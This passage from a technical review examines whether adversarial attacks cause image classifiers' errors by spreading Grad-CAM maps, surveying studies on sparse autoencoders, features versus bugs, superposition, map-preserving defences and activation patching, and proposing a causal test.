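$$\lVert h - \operatorname{Dec}(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = \operatorname{Enc}(h)$$

where the second term keeps most entries at zero. Researchers treat each entry as one feature and check which pictures activate it.

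In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used SAEs to count the active features at five points in a ResNet-18. The table gives averages over 100,000 images per condition.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
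| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, where researchers normally compute Grad-CAM maps, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM images activated only 2% more. The comparison did not include images with random noise, so it does not show how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

An SAE could also misrepresent attacked pictures because they differ from the ones it was trained on. Stevinson and colleagues tested for this in a version of CLIP by replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. The attacks had reduced accuracy to 0%, and replacing the activations at layers 2, 5 and 8 raised it to only 1% to 2%, so the reconstructions had kept most of what made the attacks work. At layer 11, the replacement raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 11% and lowered it on clean ones from 100%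 to 86%, so the SAE is less reliable there.

An attack can change features that have no obvious connection to the wrong answer. *Line of Sight* (2025) used PGD to change a vision-language model's answer and found that the difference in activations usually involved hundreds of SAE features. The features that changed most seemed random and did not correspond to the attack's target class.

Some features respond to attacks consistently enough to be useful for detection. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) ranks each feature by how much its average response differs between clean and attacked images, then uses the top features as a detector. This is consistent with *Line of Sight*, because a feature can be a good sign of a perturbation without representing the target class.

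SAE features can also look stable when the model's answers change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on heavily blurred pictures, which raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. They measured the cosine similarity between the SAE features of each clean picture and its blurred version, using SAEs trained on the second-to-last layer. The distribution of similarities was almost the same for the original and fine-tuned models. Cosine similarity gives no extra weight to features that affect the answer, so it may have missed changes in them.

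*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audits 22 vision-language models using several of these tools together, including class activation maps, SAEs and analysis of individual attention heads. The images contain misleading text or are naturally hard to classify, and none have optimised pixel perturbations.

### When the answer changes

Another method applies the model's final classifier to an earlier layer. In a vision transformer, the classifier normally reads the class token $c^{(L)}$ from the last layer $L$. Applying it to the token from layer $l$ gives

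$$p^{(l)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W c^{(l)} + b\big)$$

which is the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Gao and colleagues used this to find the layer at which the correct class first had the highest score on corrupted pictures. Fine-tuned models reached it earlier than the original model, with a bigger difference for blur than for noise. Models fine-tuned on the strongest corruption pulled ahead in the middle and later layers.

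The same readout on an attacked picture would show at which layer the wrong class overtakes the right one. A Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer cannot show this, because it combines the effects of all the layers before it. But the classifier was trained only on the last layer's output, so a low readout score for "dog" at layer 4 may mean that information about the dog is there in a different form.

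### Self-attention entropy at different depths

Gao and colleagues found that the change in self-attention entropy under blur and noise was negative in the early layers and positive in the deeper ones. They first interpret a negative difference as meaning that attention was more concentrated for the corrupted picture, but then interpret the original model's high positive difference under blur the same way. Because these interpretations contradict each other, it is uncertain which layers concentrated their attention and which spread it, although the results clearly show that the sign reverses.

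The change in attention entropy reverses between layers, so measuring a single layer can mislead, even if we don't know which layers rise and which fall. Two researchers using the same model and pictures could report opposite effects of blur because they chose different layers. The average change over all layers could be close to zero even if most layers had changed. Gradient attacks might produce a different pattern because, unlike blur and noise, they are optimised to change the model's answer.

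### Layer entropy under universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that makes a model give wrong answers on many different pictures. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied how such perturbations affect the entropy of a whole layer. They took the activations $\chi_l$ of layer $l$, applied softmax to them, and calculated

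$$H_l = -\sum_k p_l(k)\log p_l(k), \qquad p_l = \operatorname{softmax}(\chi_l)$$

where $k$ runs over the neurons in the layer. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, the values for clean and attacked pictures were similar. In the middle layers, some attacked pictures had lower values, and in the deep layers attacked pictures were clearly lower. The researchers saw similar results in six other networks.

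They suggest that a few strong features from the perturbation dominate the prediction. As further evidence, they report that the entropy of the Grad-CAM maps also dropped in the deep layers when they fed the network only the perturbation. The entropy for attacked images followed the entropy for the perturbation more closely than it followed the entropy for clean images.

As with heatmaps, though, softmax makes the entropy depend on the size of the values. Two neurons with activations of 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.84 bits. Doubling the activations to 2 and 0 lowers the entropy to 0.53 bits, even though only the first neuron is active in both cases. A universal perturbation could therefore lower the layer entropy just by making the activations larger.

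Layer entropy can be low while map entropy is high. If an attack makes one channel strongly active in every cell, that channel dominates the pooled features, so their entropy is low. If the channel also dominates the map for the explained class, the map is almost uniform and its entropy is close to the maximum.

The result also seems to conflict with the SAE counts, in which PGD activated many more features in the last stage. But a count doesn't measure how strong each feature is, so a few dominant features could appear alongside hundreds of weak ones. The PGD attack Gorton and Lewis used also differs from a universal perturbation.

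Sun and colleagues based a defence on their finding by generating pictures with low layer entropy and fine-tuning the networks to classify them correctly. The attacks' average success rate across seven networks fell from 79% to 3%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two percentage points. Because fine-tuning changes many weights at once, this result does not show that low entropy itself caused the errors.

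### Are adversarial perturbations features or bugs?

During an attack, the model's features may still be working as trained, responding to a real but invisible sign of the wrong class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). If they are right, calling the features "disrupted" is misleading, because it suggests that the attack stops them from working properly.

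They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, and use labels $y$ of +1 and −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

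To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training picture until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it with that class. The pictures looked unchanged to a person, so their new labels looked wrong. A new network trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labeled test pictures, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the classes in ordinary pictures too.

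In another experiment, they adjusted one picture until its activations in a standard network's second-to-last layer matched those of an unrelated picture. The result still looked more like the original, but its internal features were close to those of the other picture rather than disordered. With average pooling, even such a match does not determine the entropy of the Grad-CAM map.

### Attacks that teach nothing

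Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations contain no such patterns. The method attacks a network $f$ while keeping ten similar networks $f_i$ right, by minimising

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

On CIFAR-10, these attacks fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

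Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class in the list as the wrong label. A network trained on the PGD pictures classified 23.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 43.7% in the original experiment, which limited the perturbations differently. A network trained on the new attack's pictures classified 2.5% correctly, well below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to give visible objects the wrong labels.

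Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought the result supported a link between features and transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the attacks that did not transfer to other networks.

Others questioned how much the original experiment had shown. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust features in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary supervised training. They trained networks on pictures restricted to one kind of feature, with supervised training and with three methods that need no labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. They then put a linear classifier on top of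 each network. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, its accuracy relative to training on normal pictures was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training.

### The mix depends on the budget

More recently, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two kinds of attack are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs to get $\tilde f$. Their score is

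$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of class probabilities and $\rho_{y,y'}$ is its average for clean pictures from the original and the target class. A score near 0 means that the attack is particular to one network. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the picture had changed class.

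The table shows the results for PGD on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column includes only attacks that changed the answer.

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy under attack | Attacks with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest budget exploited quirks of one network, but almost none did at 8/255, a common budget in research on CIFAR-10. The larger attacks are probably better described as adding misleading features than as disrupting features. The method assumes that networks trained in the same way learn similar features, and Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets. They also think the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum.

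### Features that overlap

A third explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions $v_j$ that stand for the features then cannot all be at right angles, so reading out feature $j$ also picks up some of the others:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

Here $a_j$ is the true strength of feature $j$, and the sum is interference. On ordinary pictures, few features are active and the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their interference adds up to a strong signal for the wrong class. This would fit the seemingly random features reported in *Line of Sight*.

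Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in small artificial networks, where PGD's perturbations closely matched the ones they had predicted from the overlaps. When each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted much of each attack's effect on the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but the networks were about as easy to attack. Superposition can therefore make a network vulnerable, but networks with little superposition can be vulnerable too.

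### Why entropy cannot settle the dispute

All three explanations can produce the same map. In the example with the dog and cat channels, the extra 0.1 in each cat cell might come from a faint texture that is typical of cats, a quirk of one network's weights, or interference among many unrelated features. The activations are the same in each case, so the maps and their entropies are also the same.

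The experiments in this dispute needed information that a single network's map does not contain. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the attacked pictures, Crawford and colleagues checked whether other networks responded to the same perturbation, and Stevinson and colleagues measured the overlap between class directions. A researcher could also compute map entropy for the other networks, but their predictions would already show whether the attack had transferred to them.

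## Does the change in the map cause the wrong answer?

A Grad-CAM map cannot cause a wrong answer, because the network never uses the map to compute its answer. The causal claim has to be about the activations used to compute the map. The claim would be that the perturbation spreads the evidence for the true class over more of the picture, and that this spreading causes the wrong answer.

In some networks, the change in the map can cause the wrong answer. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, and its final linear layer gives the cells weights of 2 and −1 for "dog". On the clean picture, the cells have activations of 3 and 0, so the dog logit is 6. If an attack changes the activations to 1.5 and 1.5, their total stays the same, but the logit falls to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The entropy of the dog map rises from 0 to 1 bit. Here, spreading the activation lowers the logit, and undoing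 the spread would bring the logit back to 6.

Spreading in the last convolutional layer cannot cause an error in ResNet-50 or in Inception v3, the network that Wu and colleagues attacked, because average pooling ignores how activations are arranged. Spreading in earlier layers could still cause an error, because the convolutions that follow respond to that arrangement.

Anyone claiming that the change in the map causes the error must also specify which class the map is for. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) distinguishes perturbations that mainly suppress evidence for the true class from those that mainly promote the wrong one. An attack that works only by promotion can leave the true class's map unchanged, in which case the spread of that map could not explain the error.

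### Three causal structures

A changed map and a wrong answer can occur together for three reasons:

- Mediation: the perturbation spreads out the activations, and the spread-out activations produce the wrong answer.
- Common cause: the perturbation spreads out some activations and also changes others, and only the other changes produce the wrong answer.
- Changed label: the perturbation produces the wrong answer, and the map changes because the researcher now computes it for a different class.

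The diagnostic argument requires that the attack cause the wrong answer through the spread in the map. If the attack instead causes the spread and the error separately, a wider map could still help to detect attacks, but preventing the spread would not prevent the error. Computing the Grad-CAM map for the same class before and after the attack rules out the possibility that the map widened only because the predicted label changed.

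Causal mediation analysis gives the difference between mediation and a common cause a precise form. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) describes how researchers apply it to networks: they divide the effect of a change in the input into an indirect path through a chosen internal activation and a direct path around it. Let $D(x, m)$ be the true class's lead over the wrong class, in logits, when the network processes picture $x$ but the chosen activations have the values $m$. With $x$ and $m$ for the clean picture and $x'$ and $m'$ for the attacked one,

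$$D(x',m') - D(x,m) = \underbrace{D(x',m') - D(x',m)}_{\text{through the chosen activations}} + \underbrace{D(x',m) - D(x,m)}_{\text{around them}}$$

To measure $D(x',m)$, the researcher runs the attacked picture through the network, replaces the chosen activations with their values from the clean picture, and computes the remaining layers.

If $m$ is all the activations in the last convolutional layer, restoring it gives back the clean answer under every attack, because the rest of the network receives no other input. That result therefore can't show whether the spreading of the map caused the wrong answer. A useful test has to restore only the aspect of the activations that made the map wider.

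### Confounds

Perturbation size can create a correlation between maps and errors even if neither affects the other. Suppose an attack changes 20% of the maps and 20% of the answers at a small perturbation budget, and 90% of each at a large one, with the two kinds of change independent at each budget. In an equal mix of the two budgets, the answer is wrong for 77% of the pictures with changed maps and for 28% of the others. Within either budget, the error rate is the same whether or not the map changed. The repeated attacks by Wu and colleagues have this problem, since overlap fell as the perturbation grew.

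The model's confidence before the attack is a second confound. Among the pictures whose clean maps matched the object poorly, Wu and colleagues found that average confidence in the correct label was 0.89 where the attack later succeeded and 0.79 where it failed. A difference between the two groups' maps after the attack may therefore partly reflect this earlier difference in confidence.

Falling confidence can also raise entropy without any spreading. The earlier map, with four cells at 1 and 45 at 0.1, has an entropy of 4.85 bits. If an attack halves only the four bright cells, the entropy rises to 5.31 bits, because the background now has a larger share of a smaller total. In a network with average pooling, a lower total also means a lower logit for that class. A correlation between higher entropy and lost confidence would then follow from how both are calculated.

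The complexity of the picture also matters. In *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models on ordinary, unattacked pictures. They computed the entropy of the self-attention weights over the image tokens at the last generated token and averaged it across layers. As this entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8 nats, accuracy fell from about 76% to 65%.

Ge and colleagues measured self-attention entropy, not the entropy of a Grad-CAM map, but their result shows how diffuse attention can correlate with errors without an adversary. They also measured texture, as the share of pixels that an edge detector marks, and colour, as the entropy of the hues. Attention entropy rose with both. Questions about busy pictures may be harder to answer whether or not the attention is diffuse. Pictures with more image tokens could also have higher entropy, because the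 researchers did not divide it by its maximum.

The paper concludes that complex pictures impair reasoning by dispersing attention. Its evidence for this causal chain is two correlations, one between complexity and entropy and one between entropy and accuracy. The researchers also developed a method that finds the regions relevant to a question, hides the rest of the picture and enlarges what remains. This raised the accuracy of a small Qwen2.5-VL model on questions about text in pictures from 72.8% to 76.4%. The improvement could come from more focused attention, but also from fewer distractions or larger text.

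The last confound is selection. If a study shows maps only for successful attacks, readers cannot tell how often maps change when attacks fail. Including failed attacks helps, but if they come from other pictures, the comparison also reflects whatever made those pictures harder to attack. Comparing successful and failed attacks on the same picture is better.

### Training a model to keep its maps

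If spread-out activations cause errors, preventing the spread should prevent errors. The defence by Wu and colleagues relies on this. It adds the penalty on map differences mentioned earlier, the preservation loss, to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. With $g(x)$ for the clean map and $g(x')$ for the attacked one, the loss is

$$L_p = \lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert_1$$

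The table compares the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of ordinary adversarial training. Both methods trained on StepLL attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.67% | 80.85% |
| FGSM | 59.13% | 68.96% |
| Iterated FGSM | 43.74% | 60.29% |
| StepLL | 66.29% | 76.59% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 1.29% | 7.93% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.02% | 0.36% |

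The improvement on FGSM is large, but the method changed two other things. A rectification loss rewards the network when hiding the highlighted region changes its prediction a lot. The training set also includes pictures from a second round of the attack.

The second round seems to explain much of the gain. Wu and colleagues report that their method with only one round reached 62.4% accuracy under StepLL, below the 66.29% for ordinary adversarial training. Under an iterated version of StepLL, adding the second round while keeping both map losses raised accuracy from 6.0% to 71.5%.

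They also varied the weight of the preservation loss while keeping the other loss weights fixed, and accuracy fell when they removed the preservation loss. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that preserving maps helps. But the comparison is between two differently trained networks, and the preservation loss can change any of a network's parameters. So the network may have become less sensitive to perturbations in general, with stable maps as a by-product.

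Wu and colleagues ran an experiment in the opposite direction, adding a term to the attack that rewards moving the map. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 3.8% to 3.3% for StepLL and from 13.6% to 10.8% for FGSM. The added term also changed the perturbation in other ways, so the change in the map may not have caused even this drop.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, used Grad-CAM maps to alter the pictures instead of the loss, then retrained a small convolutional network on them. In one version, they blurred the regions that a ResNet-50's maps did not highlight. In another, they removed regions that the small network's maps highlighted but the ResNet-50's did not.

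Blurring raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 9.89% at a budget of 0.1, but this is not evidence that the network still recognised the objects. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that gave every picture the same label would score 10%. Accuracy also stayed between 9.3% and 10.5% as the budget grew tenfold, as it would for such a network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with blurring was also close to the 1% expected by chance, at between 0.74% and 1.20%.

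When Wang and colleagues removed regions, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points under FGSM but did not consistently improve under PGD. They changed both the images and the weights, and did not compare their masks with random masks of the same size. They also did not measure whether the maps became more stable under attack, so the experiment cannot link stability to accuracy.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, report much larger gains. With a ResNet-50 on Caltech101 and a PGD budget of 0.02, their method was right on 98.23% of attacked pictures, compared with 38.51% after standard training. Their adversarial loss has two parts:

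$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(x')\big) + 0.2\,\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\rVert_2$$

The first part penalises changes in the class probabilities $f$, and the second penalises changes in the Grad-CAM map $\Phi$. A separate guidance loss pulls each map towards a greyscale copy of the picture, which roughly shows where the objects are. Training also uses blends of two pictures from the same class.

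Chen and colleagues removed the guidance loss and the adversarial loss in turn. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of their eight datasets.

| Dataset | Standard training | Without adversarial loss | Without guidance loss | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 11.32% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 7.42% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 17.22% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
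| Location 100 | 12.13% | 26.64% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

Most of the robustness comes from the adversarial loss. Without the guidance loss, accuracy was higher on five of the eight datasets, equal on one and lower on two. But the researchers never tested the two parts of the adversarial loss, the penalty on changes in the probabilities and the map penalty, separately. Penalising changes in the probabilities is a direct way to make predictions robust and might have produced nearly the same accuracy without the map penalty.

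They also give a theoretical argument. If two pictures differ only in their background, by $\Delta$, the change in the output has the bound

$$\lVert f(x+\Delta) - f(x)\rVert \le \lVert \nabla_{\text{bg}} f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla_{\text{bg}} f$ is the gradient with respect to the background pixels and $\kappa$ limits how fast the explanation can change. The proof treats the explanation as the gradient with respect to the pixels, whereas the main experiments use Grad-CAM. An attack can also change the pixels of the object, which the bound does not cover. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that a map can be very stable and still point to a misleading region.

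### What an attribution says about other inputs

A causal claim is also a claim about what the model would have done if something had been different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when attributions can support such claims. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its average output for a set of baseline inputs, such as a black image. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

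Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory, have both properties. For a model $f$ with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. The score would be 1 whether $f$ rose steadily from 0 to 1 or rose from 0 to 2 halfway and then fell to 1. But slightly increasing the input from its actual value would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second.

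The theorem makes this general. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the picture, such as "the output rises with this input" and "it falls". Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed probabilities of a correct decision under each description, for the least favourable model that fits it. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

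Tossing a coin does as well as any rule based on the scores, which would include a threshold on the entropy of an integrated gradients map. This result requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the picture and another way further from it, as neural networks can. It does not show that every inference about a particular trained network is wrong.

The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is not complete as a score for pixels, because its values do not add up to a difference in the model's output. In a network with average pooling, the map before ReLU is a score for cells that accounts for the whole logit except the bias. But the step from cells to logit is then linear, so it lacks the flexibility the theorem needs, and the effect of changing an activation is already known exactly. In VGG-16, the cell scores are generally not complete either, because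 Grad-CAM averages the gradients.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that plain gradients can show whether a model is sensitive to an input, provided the change is small enough. This result does not carry over to Grad-CAM either, because the map combines averaged gradients with activations. On image data, they tested SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME on two questions: whether raising a pixel would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. All five performed close to random guessing. The tests did not include Grad-CAM, whose cells are too coarse for questions about single pixels.

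They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times with altered inputs. Jiang and colleagues take a similar approach. They state that their Grad-CAM maps do not "establish causal contribution", and they test the importance of the object they added to each picture by painting it white. After this change, 597 of 1,130 successful attacks (52.8%) no longer produced the target class.

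The experiment did not include an equally large white control region, so it does not show how much any white patch would disrupt an attack. The rate was similar whether the added object belonged to the target class (54.6%) or only shared some visual features with it (51.0%), so the object did not have to belong to the target class to matter. A failed attack could also produce the kind of map expected from a successful one. In one case, the map for "ambulance" was bright on an added minivan, but "ambulance" ranked only third.

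### Putting activations back

Removing part of a picture changes the input to every layer. Activation patching is more precise: a researcher stores activations from one run of the model and inserts them into another. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) uses it on vision-language models by inserting activations from a picture of a puppy into a run on a picture of a goat. It measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers:

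$$P_{\text{patched}}(\text{correct}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{correct})$$

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches activations in both directions between two runs on the same picture with different prompts. For a picture of a blue strawberry, one prompt asks what colour the strawberry is in the picture, and the other asks what colour strawberries usually are. The paper reports the change in logits and also how often patching changes the model's top answer, which is easier to interpret. Neither study restores clean activations in a run on an adversarially attacked picture.

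Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, come closest, but patch in the opposite direction. They run the clean picture and replace some feature maps in the first convolutional layer with those from the attacked picture. For a chosen set of channels $S$, the layer's output becomes

$$h^S_k = \begin{cases} h'_k & k \in S \\ h_k & k \notin S \end{cases}$$

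where $h_k$ is the clean feature map of channel $k$ and $h'_k$ the attacked one. The network then finishes as usual.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-20 and a strong version of PGD, replacing three particular channels out of 16 lowered accuracy by 98 percentage points on pictures the network had classified correctly. Most of the other 559 possible sets of three had little effect, so the number of channels replaced cannot explain the drop. In an EfficientNetV2 on Imagenette, replacing four of 32 channels was enough to lower accuracy by more than 50 points.

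The control sets had the same number of channels, but the attack may not have changed those channels as much. The most harmful channels tended to have filters with larger weights, which amplify any noise in the input. With the C&W attack and an attack that uses only the model's outputs, accuracy fell this far only when almost all the channels were replaced. The channels that mattered most were largely the same for all three attacks.

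These experiments show that particular attacked activations can be enough to cause an error, but not that restoring them would repair it. If either of two attacked channels can break the prediction on its own, inserting one into a clean run causes an error, but restoring one in an attacked run does not fix it, because the other is still attacked. Coppola and Lee also did not compute heatmaps, so it is unknown whether the harmful channels would have changed the spread of a Grad-CAM map.

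*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports two tests on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Amplifying filters associated with a class, to see whether the prediction switches to that class, had an effect of 69.6 percentage points. Turning off eight such filters, to see whether the network stops recognising the class, had an effect of 34.7 percentage points. Both tests used the same number of randomly chosen filters as a comparison. A test of the Grad-CAM claim needs a similar control.

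### A test of the claim

A suitable study could use VGG-16, whose final layers treat different positions differently, and include ResNet-50 as a check. The researchers would take about 1,000 pictures that both networks classify correctly and attack each one with PGD aimed at ten wrong classes. They would choose a perturbation size at which about half of the attacks succeed. Many pictures would then have both successful and failed attacks of the same size, which would rule out differences between pictures as an explanation.

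Researchers could create random noise of equal size by shuffling each perturbation's values across the pixels, which preserves its size but destroys its pattern. They would compute every map for the true class and repeat the analysis for the attack's target class, without switching to whichever class the model predicts. For each map, they would record the entropy, the sum of the cells and the overlap with the clean image's map. They would also compare attacks that lowered the true class's logit by similar amounts, because weaker evidence for that class can raise entropy by itself.

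A second attribution method should not use the same gradients as Grad-CAM. Covering small patches of the image and measuring how much the true class's logit drops would work, and unlike LIME, it involves no random sampling.

The next step is to restore the arrangement of the activations without restoring their strength. Let $A^k$ be the clean feature map of channel $k$ and $A'^k$ the attacked one. The researchers would run the attacked picture and replace each feature map in the chosen layer with

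$$\tilde A^k_{ij} = A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\sum_{u,v} A'^k_{uv}}{\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}}$$

This gives each channel the spatial arrangement it has on the clean picture but keeps its total activation from the attacked one. Channels that are inactive on the clean picture would stay as they are. The researchers would then recompute the map to confirm that its entropy had moved back towards the clean value.

The matched control would restore randomly chosen channels to their clean values until the activations had changed by the same overall distance as in the main edit. This would measure how much any partial return to the clean activations helps. A further comparison would do the opposite of the main edit, keeping the attacked arrangement and restoring the clean totals.

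In the last layer of ResNet-50, restoring the arrangement must leave every logit unchanged, because pooling discards the arrangement. Any other result would indicate an error in the code. In VGG-16 and in earlier layers of ResNet-50, restoring it might change the logits.

The main outcome would be the share of wrong answers that return to the true class. The researchers could also measure how much of the true class's lost lead returns:

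$$R = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}$$

$R$ is 0 if the edit has no effect and 1 if it restores the whole lead. The final step would be to insert the attacked arrangement into clean runs and check whether it is enough to cause errors.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Failed attacks or random noise raise entropy as much as successful attacks | Against the claim: the rise does not distinguish errors |
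| Entropy rises for the predicted class but not for a fixed class | Against the claim: the label changed |
| Successful attacks raise entropy more, but restoring the arrangement repairs no more answers than the control | Against the claim: common cause more likely |
| Restoring the arrangement repairs many more answers than the control, and inserting the attacked arrangement causes errors | For the claim: mediation |

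The result could also fall in between. If restoring the arrangement corrected 60% of the wrong answers and the control corrected 10%, spreading would be a major cause of errors in that network under that attack. If the figures were 15% and 10%, spreading would cause some errors, but most would have another cause. If restoring the totals corrected most of the answers, the attack more likely caused the errors by changing how strongly the features responded rather than where they responded.
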